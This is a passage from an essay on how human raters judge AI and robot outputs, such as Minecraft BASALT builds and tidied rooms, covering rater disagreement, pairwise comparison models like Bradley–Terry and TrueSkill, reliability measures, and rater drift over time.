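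For the Minecraft tasks, the findings suggest that raters would agree more about which waterfall is more scenic than about which house looks better. I wouldn't expect the gap to be exactly the same, because a player builds the waterfall and chooses where to stand for the picture, and the rater judges both. The house also has to match the style of a particular village, which gives raters a standard that Vessel and colleagues' participants didn't have when they judged how pleasing a building was.

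### When raters weigh the same things differently

Giving style and harm different weights can reverse the verdict on a single pair of houses, and it can also lower agreement over a whole collection. Suppose two raters agree perfectly on every house's style and on how little harm its builder did to the village, and that these two qualities vary equally and independently. One rater's overall score is 80% style and 20% harmlessness, and the other's is the reverse. Their overall scores then correlate at only

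(0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.32 / 0.68 ≈ 0.47.

If the best-looking houses tend to be the ones whose builders tore up a farm, so that the two qualities correlate at −0.3, the figure drops to 0.20.

Both raters would give the same scores again next week, so generalizability theory would count their difference as pattern noise, along with differences of taste. Specific questions can separate the two. Here three raters compare house A with house B:

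| Question | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which house better matches the village's style? | A | A | B |
| Which player did more harm to the village? | A | A | A |
| Which player did better overall? | A | B | B |

Raters 1 and 2 disagree overall because rater 1 puts style first and rater 2 puts harm first. Clearer instructions about priorities would probably resolve this. Raters 1 and 3 disagree about the style itself, which such instructions would not change. If two raters had disagreed about the harm, someone could replay the video to check whether one of them had missed a broken fence. The table also shows that agreement can be misleading, because raters 2 and 3 both choose B but would disagree about two houses whose builders had done no harm.

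The 2022 BASALT forms asked questions of this kind, so an analyst could estimate what each frequent rater cared about by checking which specific answers best predicted that rater's overall choices. The estimate could be wrong, because a rater who already prefers house A may also choose it on style and location to match. Written reasons offer another check. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) argues that the distribution of answers reveals little about why people disagree, and that explanations in their own words help show their reasons.

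Raters may differ about whose taste the question concerns. Leder and colleagues told half of their participants to ignore their own taste and judge what other people in general would like. For faces, this instruction raised the scores but hardly changed the ranking, and the two groups' averages correlated at 0.98. For abstract paintings, the averages correlated at only 0.64. Each group's averages had a reliability of about 0.92, so noise alone would have lowered the correlation only to about 0.92. Similarly, "Is this waterfall beautiful?" could mean "Do I find it beautiful?" or "Would most people find it beautiful?", and raters who read it differently may rank the waterfalls differently.

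### Averaging disagreement or keeping it

Suppose a town is going to build one waterfall in a public park. Thousands of people will see it, and nobody's taste should count more than anyone else's, so it makes sense to choose the design with the highest average score. Averaging over many raters also makes the choice depend less on who was on the panel. Kahneman and colleagues object to noise for much the same reason, arguing that people who have committed the same crime should not get different sentences because they had different judges. Noise can be large; Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that only about a quarter of an employee's performance rating reflects actual performance, and that the rest is noise.

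Even in the park, an average doesn't show how much visitors disagree. A design that everyone scores 6 has the same average as one that half the visitors score 9 and half score 3. A town with room for only one waterfall might prefer the first design, while a town with several parks might build the second in one of them and something quite different in another.

The average is a much poorer guide to one person's home. Suppose seven people out of ten think a stack of books beside the bed is untidy, but the owner is one of the other three. A robot that follows the majority will put her books away every day, and she will have to take them out again. The robot can't tell from the seven-to-three split which side she is on, but the disagreement means it should ask her. If all ten people had agreed that a banana skin on the carpet was untidy, the robot could probably pick it up without asking.

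Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, made an influential case for keeping disagreement. They studied people labeling the meaning of sentences and called the idea of a single correct answer a fallacy. In their view, the spread of a crowd's answers is a useful record of the range of reasonable interpretations. *Empirical methodology for crowdsourcing ground truth* later compared majority voting with methods that measure disagreement, using four tasks, including ones on medical texts and sounds. It concluded that measuring disagreement is essential for good data.

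Aroyo and Welty go further and claim that, outside mathematics, truth is entirely relative and most closely related to consensus. That is hard to accept for the room with toys under the bed, which every rater passed. Their practical proposal doesn't depend on this claim, because a town or a robot's designer can record the range of opinions without believing that every opinion is equally well founded.

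Some disagreement is error and not worth keeping. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) uses "error" only for labels that people give for invalid reasons, such as sloppiness, misunderstood instructions or a faulty interface. It cites an analysis of two sets of human preferences used to train chatbots, where over 30% of examples contained disagreement and fewer than a quarter of those cases were pure error. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) likewise found in a case study that disagreement came largely from stable tendencies of individual raters and consistent relations between raters, rather than from random fluctuation. Neither result comes from tasks involving waterfalls or living rooms, and a stable tendency can still be a mistake. A rater who ignores harm to the village has misunderstood the task if the instructions make that harm a reason to fail the house, but has a legitimate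 reading if the instructions leave the priorities open.

Several researchers now try not to decide in advance whether disagreement is error. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) does not treat variation as wholly signal or wholly noise. In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) use information about raters' backgrounds to remove careless answers while preserving systematic disagreement between groups. Their method recovered the right answers better than traditional ways of combining ratings on artificial data, but this is a favourable test because the researchers decide how the groups differ. Hönekopp's results suggest that private taste in faces is only weakly tied to background. If the same is true of houses, a method that looks for differences between groups will miss much of this private taste.

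Occasion noise seems worth averaging away for both the park and the living room, since a rater's bad day isn't evidence of what anyone wants. Whether to average stable disagreement depends on who has to live with the result. An organiser who doesn't yet know who that is can store each rater's answers separately and average them later, but can't recover the spread of opinion from an average alone.

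## Should raters compare two results or score one?

On an absolute scale, a rater scores a single result or marks it as a pass or fail. In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two results and says which is better, or calls a draw. Comparisons are popular because people usually find them easier and because strict and lenient raters can give the same answers. Turning these comparisons into a ranking requires a statistical model.

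### From choices to scores

The models estimate the quality of each result by finding the values that best explain the raters' choices. They don't just count wins, because a waterfall that beat nine poor ones may be worse than one that lost half its comparisons against good ones.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed the first well-known model of this kind in 1927. He assumed that a result makes a slightly different impression each time someone looks at it, and that people choose whichever result impresses them more at that moment. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, use a simple version in which the noise follows a bell curve. (This is Nihar Shah, not the Shah who organised BASALT.) The chance that A beats B is then

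P(A beats B) = Φ((*a* − *b*) / *s*),

where *a* and *b* are the two qualities, *s* is the typical size of the noise in the difference between them, and Φ is the cumulative normal curve. If raters choose A 75% of the time, A's quality is 0.67*s* above B's. If they choose A 60% of the time, the gap is only 0.25*s*.

The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, gives similar answers with simpler arithmetic. Each result has a positive strength λ, and

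P(A beats B) = λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B).

Suppose waterfall A wins 20 of its 30 comparisons with waterfall B, and B wins 20 of its 30 with waterfall C. A is twice as strong as B, and B is twice as strong as C, so their strengths are 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has compared A with C, but the model predicts that A would win 4 / (4 + 1) = 80% of the time.

Now suppose raters compare A with C 30 times, and A wins only 18. No strengths fit all three results exactly. The usual solution is to choose the strengths that make the raters' choices most probable. In this model, those strengths make each waterfall's expected number of wins equal its actual number, which is 38 for A, 30 for B and 22 for C. The strengths are about 1.44 for A, 1 for B and 0.69 for C.

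| Pair | Actual wins for the first | Predicted by the model |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 67% | 59% |
| B against C | 67% | 59% |
| A against C | 60% | 68% |

With 30 comparisons per pair, gaps of this size could easily be due to chance. If they persisted over hundreds of comparisons, a single score per waterfall would not be enough. Raters might be choosing between A and B by height, but between A and C by the view.

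TrueSkill, the system behind the BASALT scores, updates its estimates after every comparison. It gives each program a mean, the current estimate of its quality, and an uncertainty, which shrinks as evidence comes in. It also predicts a draw when two performances differ by less than a set amount, called the draw margin.

Suppose two new programs both start with a mean of 0 and an uncertainty of 1. Each program's performance varies by about 0.5 from one video to the next, and the draw margin is 0.41, so equally good programs draw 44% of the time. If a rater prefers the first program, its mean rises to 0.61, the other's falls to −0.61, and both uncertainties fall to 0.85. If the rater calls a draw, both means stay at 0 and both uncertainties fall to 0.78. The draw reduces uncertainty more because it suggests that the gap is small, while a win could result from a gap of almost any size.

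### What a comparison removes and what it keeps

When one rater compares two waterfalls, the rater's severity affects both equally and cancels out, leaving

(difference in quality) + (difference in personal reactions) + (difference in passing effects).

The lenient and strict raters, whose scores for each of the four rooms differed by three points, would therefore choose the same room in all six possible pairs.

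Having one person compare two results helps more when more of the noise comes from severity. In the previous section's invented waterfall scores, severity accounted for only 0.15 of the variation, and stable personal reactions for 0.35. If two different people each score one waterfall from a random pair, the better waterfall gets the higher score about 68% of the time. If one person compares the two, they pick the better one only slightly more often, about 70% of the time. If severity and personal reactions swapped shares, the comparison would raise the figure from 68% to 74%.

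An analyst can also remove a rater's severity without comparisons, by subtracting each rater's average from that rater's scores. This works if each rater has scored several results and nobody has received an unusually good or bad batch.

Neither method removes differences of taste or weighting. A rater who puts style first and one who puts harm first will still choose different houses. A ranking can also conceal such differences completely, as when three raters have these firm opinions about three waterfalls:

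| Rater | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | A | B | C |
| Rater 2 | B | C | A |
| Rater 3 | C | A | B |

Waterfall A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same strength, as it might if the raters had tossed coins.

### The better of two failures

When raters compare two results, a player who builds two walls of a house beats one who builds nothing. A program could therefore win every comparison in a competition without ever completing the task, and no one could tell from its score.

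The scores also have no fixed zero. In the Bradley–Terry model, multiplying every strength by ten changes none of the predictions. Shah and colleagues, who organised the 2021 BASALT competition, warn that their scores are meaningful only relative to the group of programs that raters compared, and are hard to compare across years.

Their final calculation illustrates the problem. For each task, they subtracted the entrants' average TrueSkill score from each program's score, then divided by the entrants' standard deviation or 1, whichever was larger. The minimum of 1 kept tiny differences on a task from turning into large ones. Suppose three programs have TrueSkill scores of 1, 0 and −1. If a fourth program enters with a score of −4 and the other scores stay the same, the third program's final score rises from −1 to 0.

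| Program | TrueSkill score | Final score among three | Final score among four |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| Second | 0 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Third | −1 | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| Fourth | −4 | not entered | −1.60 |

The third program has moved from a full point below average to exactly average without placing a single block differently.

One fix is to include results whose quality is already known. On the scale that Milani and colleagues published for the 2022 competition, the winning program averaged 0.73 over the four tasks, compared with 2.17 and 2.43 for the human experts and −1.35 for the random program. These reference scores show that the winner was far better than random play but still well short of an expert. Milani and colleagues also released the videos, so researchers can compare a new program with the same recorded players instead of guessing how scores from different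 years relate.

The reference results must not differ too much in quality from the programs' results. If an expert beats a program in 20 comparisons out of 20, we can be 95% confident that the expert would win at least 86% of the time, but the true figure could be 87% or 99.9%. A barely acceptable waterfall would often be a more useful reference than an expert's, because if raters usually prefer a program's waterfall to it, they presumably think the program's is good enough.

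The other fix is to ask raters, after each comparison, whether each result passes on its own. Suppose program A beats program B in 80 comparisons out of 100, but raters pass A's waterfall only six times and B's only twice. The comparisons show that A is better, but only the pass counts show that neither program is reliable. The pass question does bring back the problem of differing strictness, since a strict rater will pass fewer waterfalls. The direct questions on the 2022 BASALT forms partly served the same purpose as a pass question.

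### How many comparisons does it take?

Suppose an organiser wants to know which of two programs raters prefer. A conventional test accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, in either direction, and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If raters prefer the better program in a share *p* of the comparisons where they choose a winner, the number of such comparisons needed is about

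*n* = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*))) / (*p* − 0.5)]².

For *p* = 0.60, this gives 194 comparisons with a winner. If raters call a draw 44% of the time, as they did for the BASALT houses, 56% of comparisons produce a winner, so the organiser needs 194 / 0.56, or about 350 comparisons in all.

| Preference for the better program | Comparisons with a winner | Total if 44% are draws |
|---|---|---|
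| 55% | 783 | about 1,400 |
| 60% | 194 | about 350 |
| 65% | 85 | about 150 |
| 70% | 47 | about 85 |
| 75% | 29 | about 50 |

At the 2022 competition's rate of $4.87 and about five minutes per answer, 350 comparisons of one pair of programs on one task would cost roughly $1,700 and take nearly 30 hours. Ranking many programs costs less per pair, because comparing A with B also helps to place A relative to every program B has been compared with.

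These numbers assume that the comparisons are independent. If each rater makes ten and tends to favour the same program throughout, the last nine add less information than nine independent comparisons would. Even a correlation of 0.1 between one rater's answers multiplies the required number of comparisons by 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, raising it from 194 to about 370.

A choice also discards information. Raters give the same answer, "A is better", whether they are comparing a magnificent waterfall with a puddle or two waterfalls they can hardly tell apart. If raters scored both results instead, and the gap between their scores were exactly as noisy as the impression behind their choice, about 122 scored pairs would be enough to detect the 60% preference, compared with 194 choices. For small differences in quality, choosing would need as few pairs as scoring only if it made the noise about a fifth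 smaller, and only experiments can show whether it does.

### How reliable is the ranking?

The simplest way to check consistency is to show some pairs again, either to a second person or to the same person later. If the same person sees a pair again, the organiser should swap left and right, because a rater who always clicks "left" would otherwise look perfectly consistent.

One person's choices may also contradict each other in a circle, as when somebody prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Seven waterfalls make 21 pairs and 35 groups of three, and choosing by coin toss would produce about nine circles on average. A rater who produces only one is fairly consistent. Even a careful rater may produce a circle by noticing the height in one pair and the view in the next. A rater with no circles may still disagree with everyone else.

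An analyst can test the ranking as a whole by dividing the raters into two groups at random, building a ranking from each, and correlating the two. This split-half correlation indicates how closely a different group of the same size and kind would reproduce the ranking. As with the average scores for scenery, the correlation can be very high for a large group even if its members often disagree.

Researchers in education, where examiners compare pairs of pupils' essays, often report scale separation reliability instead. They calculate it from the estimated scores and their margins of error:

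SSR = (*V* − *E*) / *V*,

where *V* is the variance of the estimated scores and *E* is the average of their squared standard errors. If *V* is 2.0 and *E* is 0.4, SSR is 0.80, which means that 80% of the spread is more than estimation error. The measure comes from a different family of statistical models, and Verhavert, De Maeyer and colleagues (2017), in *Scale Separation Reliability*, investigated what it means when it describes comparisons.

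Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, analysed 101 sets of comparisons from several disciplines. They conclude that researchers can use SSR as a substitute for inter-rater reliability, but should require 0.8 instead of the customary 0.7. They also found that ten comparisons per item are generally enough. Earlier guidance recommended more. In 49 educational assessments, reaching a reliability of 0.70 took 10 to 14 comparisons per piece of work, and reaching 0.90 took 26 to 37.

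The 2022 BASALT raters gave about 40 answers on the waterfall task for each of the 17 players, which seems high by these standards. But these comparisons have to average out variation in the programs as well as in the raters. A program may build a decent waterfall in one video and fall off the mountain in the next, whereas an essay is the same each time somebody reads it.

### Why adaptive pairing flatters the result

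Comparing a very good essay with a very bad one gives an examiner almost no information, so some systems choose each pair adaptively, matching items whose scores so far are close. The reported reliabilities can be very high. In *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012), 23 teachers and examiners judged 564 geography essays with a reliability of 0.97.

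Tom Bramley, a researcher at Cambridge Assessment, found that adaptive pairing itself inflates SSR. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, which is broadly favourable to the method, accepts that his 2015 investigation identified a problem in the adaptive part of the algorithm.

This inflation can happen even if raters toss coins to choose between eight identical waterfalls. Four waterfalls win their first comparison by luck, and the system matches them with each other. The two that win again appear to have beaten strong opponents, so their scores rise further than they would have against opponents drawn at random. The scores of those that keep losing fall further for the same reason. This spreads out the scores, which raises *V* and SSR even though the waterfalls don't differ in quality. Because the system stops matching the top with the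 bottom, raters rarely make the comparisons that would show the ranking is wrong.

The 2022 BASALT website also chose pairs adaptively. Milani and colleagues don't report SSR, but a figure calculated from their data would probably be too high. Setting aside a few hundred randomly chosen pairs would provide a fairer check.

### Do people choose more consistently than they score?

The high reliability of comparison in education is weak evidence that comparing works better than scoring, because comparison usually involves more judgements of each essay. If one examiner's mark has a reliability of 0.5, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the average of ten examiners' marks a reliability of 0.91. A fair test would therefore set ten comparisons per essay against several marks per essay, not one.

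*Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking* uses three sets of judgements of the same 150 essays, each about 500 words long, from an English examination for 16-year-olds. Examiners had marked the essays out of 40, one group compared them in adaptive pairs, and a separate group compared them in random pairs. Researchers can therefore test whether the format makes a difference once the amount of judging is taken into account.

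Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, compared two ways of judging how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases are, holding the number of answers equal at about 64,000 for each. In one format, people scored each term from −4 to 4. In the other, they saw four terms and picked the most positive and the most negative. A term's score in the second format was the percentage of times people picked it as most positive minus the percentage of times they picked it as most negative.

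The split-half correlation was 0.98 for best-worst choices and 0.95 for scores. The gap was much wider for difficult phrases, such as positive phrases that contain a negation ("nothing wrong"), where the correlations were 0.79 and 0.17. When people scored the same term twice, between a few minutes and a few days apart, 37% of the second scores differed from the first, by an average of 1.27 points.

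However, a best-worst choice and a score do not take the same amount of work. Picking the best and worst of four terms settles five of the six possible pairs, while a score concerns one term. Best-worst choices matched the scores' reliability of 0.95 with 30% as many answers, so the advantage would disappear if each choice took more than about three times as long as a score. Kiritchenko and Mohammad did not measure the difference in mental effort. Four five-minute Minecraft videos are also harder to compare at once than four short phrases.

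Nihar Shah's group tested ordinary pairs in the fuller version of their work, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015). In seven experiments, they randomly assigned 100 online workers to score items or compare them. They then converted the scores into choices by checking which of two consecutive items scored higher. For most rows, the table gives the share of wrong choices. The last two rows cover tasks with no right answer, so they give the share of answers that conflicted with each other.

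| Task | Comparing | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% |
| Relevance of images to a search | 31% | 35% |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% |

Comparing two results produced fewer errors than scoring one in six of the seven tasks. The largest gains were in judging circles and notes, where people can see or hear the difference but have trouble putting a number on it. The gain was small or absent for taglines and search images, the tasks closest to "scenic", as we should expect if much of the disagreement comes from taste. People also finished the comparison version in 44% to 73% of the time that scoring took, but it showed the items in pairs and so probably asked for fewer answers.

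Comparisons can produce fewer wrong answers than scores without giving better final estimates, because each comparison contains less information. Under the study's assumptions, error grows with the number of items and shrinks with the number of answers at the same rate in both formats, so the better format depends only on how noisy the answers are and how far apart the items lie. The researchers checked this on three tasks by repeatedly drawing five workers from each version. Comparisons gave more accurate estimates for the distances and the notes. For spelling mistakes, where comparing had reduced the noise least, scores did about as well (an average squared error of 0.350 against 0.358).

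Comparisons still produced the better order in all three. They correctly ordered about 64% of the pairs of spelling passages, compared with 56% for scores, and about 77% of the pairs of distances, compared with 54% for scores. An organiser who only wants a winner may therefore prefer comparisons even where scores measure the gaps between results just as well.

The 2014 paper recommends first trying both formats on a few items with known answers, then choosing comparisons if they are sufficiently less noisy. Waterfalls have no known answers, so an organiser would have to measure how often raters disagree with each other. This measure would penalise a format that brings out honest differences of taste.

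### Robots in seven universities

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) used both formats on real robot arms. Evaluators at seven universities chose their own tasks and surroundings, then ran two control programs one after the other from closely matched starting positions, without knowing which programs they were. They scored each program's progress from 0 to 100, said which they preferred, and explained why. They made 612 comparisons among seven programs.

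Evaluators regularly gave two programs the same progress score but still clearly preferred one, for instance because it moved faster or more confidently. If two robots both put a cup in the sink but one hesitates for a minute, each deserves 100 for progress, and only the preference reflects the hesitation. Atreya and colleagues recommend reporting both progress scores and preferences.

The researchers also tested which method ranks programs most accurately. After each comparison, evaluators ran the remaining five programs on the same task and scored their progress, making 4,284 attempts in total. The average scores gave the reference, or "oracle", ranking. Rankings from the pairwise choices came closer to it than rankings from a conventional evaluation with 17 fixed tasks, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good match.

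That result supports using varied tasks more than it supports comparing over scoring. The conventional evaluation covered far fewer situations, and the oracle consisted of absolute progress scores from the same evaluators on the same tasks. When Atreya and colleagues ranked the programs using only the progress scores from the compared pairs, that ranking also matched the oracle well. Agreement with this oracle can't show whether raters noticed differences that progress scores leave out, such as one robot moving more confidently.

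Letting people choose the task conflicts with the Bradley–Terry model's assumption that all comparisons take place under the same conditions. Suppose program A succeeds at an easy task 90% of the time and B 80%, but at a harder task A succeeds 60% of the time and B 40%. If their attempts are independent, exactly one program succeeds in 26% of the easy comparisons and 52% of the hard ones. In both cases the successful program is A about nine times out of thirteen, so the easy task favors A just as strongly but separates the two programs half as often. In the remaining comparisons both succeed or both fail, and since the form required a preference, evaluators had to choose on some other basis. Atreya and colleagues therefore estimate the difficulty of each type of task along with the quality of the programs, and their rankings matched the oracle more closely than the standard model's did.

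### When some raters are guessing

The standard models give every rater's choice the same weight. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, instead suppose that rater *r* makes a real judgement with probability *q* and otherwise tosses a coin:

P(*r* prefers A to B) = *q* × λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B) + (1 − *q*) × ½.

If result A is three times as strong as result B, a fully attentive rater chooses A 75% of the time. A rater who guesses at random half the time (*q* = 0.5) chooses A 62.5% of the time. The method estimates the results' strengths and each rater's *q* together, so choices from raters who appear to guess often count for less.

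Researchers used comparisons of compressed images to test a model that accounts for rater quality. One group of raters had been screened for quality and the other had not. The researchers drew many random samples from the data and checked how often a sample produced the same best item as the full set. For the unscreened raters, this happened 62% of the time with their model and 24% with a similar model that ignores rater quality. For the screened raters, it happened over 98% of the time with either model. The order of the whole list hardly depended on the model in either group, so the benefit was mainly in picking the best item.

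The estimated *q* reflects how well a rater agrees with the others. Judging raters this way is reasonable for compressed images, where the uncompressed original should rank first. With the unscreened raters, only the new method ranked it first. Judging by agreement is riskier for waterfalls, because if seven out of ten raters like wide views and three like a sheltered pool, the three will look like guessers, however carefully they watched. Showing everyone the same pairs again would distinguish the three from real guessers.

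## Do raters' standards move while they judge?

When a rater judges the same pair of videos differently a month later, the change may be random or part of a trend. Random changes are the occasion noise described in an earlier section, and they tend to cancel out over many results. Drift is a trend in the standard a rater applies, and it doesn't cancel out. If a rater has become half a point stricter, every later result is half a point lower.

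Standards can shift in at least four ways, which have different causes and sometimes work against each other.

| What changes | Example with living rooms |
|---|---|
| The rater becomes stricter or more lenient | On Friday, the rater fails rooms that would have passed on Monday |
| The previous result affects the next judgement | A room scores higher because the room before it was lovely |
| A category widens when clear cases become rare | Once there are no more wrecked rooms, the rater calls slightly messy ones untidy |
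| The rater discovers what he or she wants | After thirty rooms, the rater decides that shoes lined up by the door are fine |

### Stricter or more lenient

Much of the evidence on changing severity comes from examinations. In *The Stability of Rater Severity in Large-Scale Assessment Programs*, Congdon and McQueen (2000) followed 16 raters who spent seven days scoring writing by 8,285 elementary-school pupils. At the end, the raters rescored the work from the first day. Ten of the 16 were significantly stricter or more lenient on the last day than on the first. Using a single estimate of a rater's severity to adjust all their scores is therefore a problem, because an adjustment that is right for one day may be wrong a few days later.

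Raters can also change without becoming stricter or more lenient. *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time* (Myford and Wolfe, 2009) analysed scores from the 2002 Advanced Placement English literature exam, which American high-school students can take for college credit. As the scoring went on, some raters became more or less accurate, and others changed how they used the score categories. Suppose a rater gives three waterfalls 2, 5 and 8 in the first week, then gives three comparable ones 4, 5 and 6 in the third. The gap between the best and worst waterfalls has shrunk from six points to two, but checking averages would miss this because the average is 5 both times.

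*The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) followed a large group of raters on the writing paper of a national English examination from 2002 to 2014. Individual raters' severity and consistency were not stable, so they were difficult, though not impossible, to predict from one year to the next.

Drift may still have little effect on final results. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* describes research on a school testing program. Scoring was fairly stable in mathematics and became slightly stricter over time for short answers in English. For English essays, raters became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The combined effect on a pupil's final score was less than one point, on tests whose scores spanned 432 to 582 points.

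That is reassuring for large examinations, where a pupil's score combines many answers and drift in opposite directions can cancel out. Drift is less likely to cancel out in a small competition. If one rater scores program A's waterfalls in the first week and program B's in the third, and becomes a point stricter in between, B loses a point relative to A. If the rater scores some of each program's waterfalls every week, the drift lowers both averages by about the same amount.

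### The pull of the previous result

A painting seems to look better after an attractive one. In *Attraction to the recent past in aesthetic judgments*, Kim, Burr and Alais (2019) picked 40 paintings at random for each participant from a set of 100 paintings of scenery and still life. According to the University of Sydney's *Beauty in the biased eye of the beholder* (2019), people rated every painting 20 times, each time in a new random order.

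Kim and colleagues found that people rated a painting higher when it followed a more attractive painting than when it followed a less attractive one. The effect was strongest when the two paintings were fairly close in attractiveness. It appeared whether people saw each painting for a full second or a quarter of a second. Psychologists call this serial dependence, the tendency to judge something as more like what came just before it.

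The same pattern occurs with pictures of food. Burg, Tahir and colleagues (2021) showed 60 food images in random order to 1,278 people from 16 countries. People rated how pleasant and how arousing each image was, and both ratings shifted towards those they had given the previous image. For arousal, the influence extended three images back. Alais, Burr and Carlson (2024), in *Positive serial dependence in ratings of food images for appeal and calories*, found a similar bias in ratings of both appeal and calories, although the bias in appeal ratings was weaker in hungrier people.

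An analysis based on the previous rating can exaggerate how much one image affects the rating of the next. A rater in a generous mood may give several high scores in a row even if the images have no influence on each other's ratings. The painting experiment can better rule this out because its random orders gave people no reason to be in a better mood after an attractive painting than after an unattractive one.

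The practical risk depends on whether all the raters see the results in the same order. In an invented example, a room that deserves a 5 gets 5.2 after a room that deserves a 9, and 4.8 after one that deserves a 1. These shifts largely cancel out in the average if each rater sees the rooms in a different random order. But if all the raters see the same order, they all give the room after the 9 an extra 0.2. Recruiting more raters won't remove this shared shift, which can even increase agreement between them.

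### When wrecked rooms become rare

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) showed that people can widen a category as clear examples of it become rare. In the first study, 21 Harvard students looked at 1,000 dots, one at a time, and said whether each was blue. The colours ranged from very purple to very blue. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end of the range. After that, the share stayed at 50% for some students and fell in steps to 6% for others. Students who saw the share fall began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue, while the other students' judgements hardly changed.

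Further studies varied the conditions:

- Warning students that blue dots would become rarer did not prevent the change.
- Neither did asking them to be consistent and offering $10 to each of the five most consistent people.
- The change occurred whether blue dots became rare gradually or suddenly.
- When blue dots became more common instead, students narrowed the category.

The last of the seven studies comes closest to testing how people judge a vague task. Eighty-four students acted as an ethics committee and approved or rejected 240 short proposals for experiments. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching but describe it as a remedy for itching. As clearly unethical proposals fell from a third of the total to about 4%, students became more likely to reject ambiguous ones.

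This kind of drift could hide a robot's progress. Suppose that in January a robot leaves 40 of 100 rooms clearly untidy and 20 borderline, and a rater fails the 40 and five of the borderline rooms. By June, only ten rooms are clearly untidy and 20 are borderline. The rater would fail 15 rooms under the January standard, but fails 25 if they now reject 15 of the borderline rooms. Failures then drop from 45 to 25 instead of to 15, which hides a third of the improvement.

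The opposite could happen in a competition where few programs build anything. Raters would rarely see a proper waterfall, so they might start to call mediocre ones beautiful.

Later experiments confirmed the basic result but also found that immediate feedback reverses it. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the dot task online, with 51 people in the main analysis. Each person judged 600 dots without feedback and 600 with immediate feedback on whether the answer was right. The researchers counted a dot as blue if it came from the blue half of the colour range, and they reduced the share of these dots from 50% to 10% in both versions. As blue dots became rare, people called more dots blue when they had no feedback, but fewer when they had it.

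The researchers suggest that people correct for whatever they can see of their own performance. People who get no feedback notice that they are answering "no" more often than before and may worry that they have become too strict, while people who get feedback notice their mistakes. Suppose a rater misjudges 10% of blue dots and 10% of purple ones. With 50 blue and 50 purple dots, the rater makes five mistakes of each kind. With ten blue and 90 purple dots, the rater wrongly calls nine dots blue and misses only one blue dot, so the feedback makes the rater seem too quick to say "blue".

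Later research suggests that the widening is real but less dependable than the first studies implied. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, asked people to find abnormal white blood cells as these became rarer. With feedback, both novices and medical professionals became more reluctant to call a cell abnormal. Without it, they showed little or no such reluctance, but neither group clearly widened the category. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe the same pattern across three practical search tasks, including spotting road hazards.

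Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe conclude from their review of earlier work that widening occurs reliably when people get no feedback, don't know how common the target is, and have no clear standard for recognising it. All three conditions usually hold for raters who judge whether rooms are tidy or waterfalls scenic. Their task also differs from judging blood cells, which are either abnormal or not, even if it is hard to tell. The review's conclusion rests on comparing different experiments, though, because no study has systematically compared clear standards with unclear ones.

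One explanation for the widening is range–frequency theory, which Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, discuss as an influential account. According to this theory, people judge an item partly by its position between the lowest and highest values they have seen, and partly by its rank among the other items. If the two count equally,

judged untidiness = ½ × (position in the range) + ½ × (share of rooms that are tidier).

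If rooms have between zero and ten stray objects, a room with five is at 0.5 in that range. When half of the other rooms are tidier, its judged untidiness is also 0.5. If the robot improves until 90% of rooms are tidier, but an occasional room still has ten stray objects, the same room's judged untidiness rises to 0.7.

The effect may extend to perception as well as the choice of words. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* reports two experiments that replicated the colour result, and a further test in which people judged how similar colours were without naming them. When 90% of the colours came from one category, these similarity judgements changed too.

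The theory doesn't easily explain some social judgements. Albrecht and Spektor cite studies in which people shifted their judgements of women's body size, but not men's, as certain bodies became rarer. If the shift were an automatic response to how often things occur, it should affect judgements of both. They suggest that media stereotypes may influence when the effect appears.

Widening and serial dependence can push the same judgement in opposite directions. A rater who has just seen a beautiful room may score the next one slightly higher, but weeks of seeing beautiful rooms may raise the rater's standard and lower that score.

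### Finding out what "tidy" means

Raters often start with a rough idea of the criterion and fill in the details as they see more cases. In *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) studied this in people who label examples to train computer programs, such as by marking e-mails as spam or not. The researchers call changes in a person's idea of the category "concept evolution" and note that these changes can make the labels inconsistent.

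Amershi and her colleagues tested two versions of a tool that lets people sort examples into their own groups while labelling. Someone rating living rooms could group all the rooms with shoes by the door, then easily find and change those ratings if they later decided that such shoes were acceptable. The research included five experiments, one of them a controlled laboratory study. People labelled more consistently with the tool than with ordinary labelling. According to Amershi's slides, a difference that large would occur by chance less than 4% of the time. She also reports that people preferred the tool.

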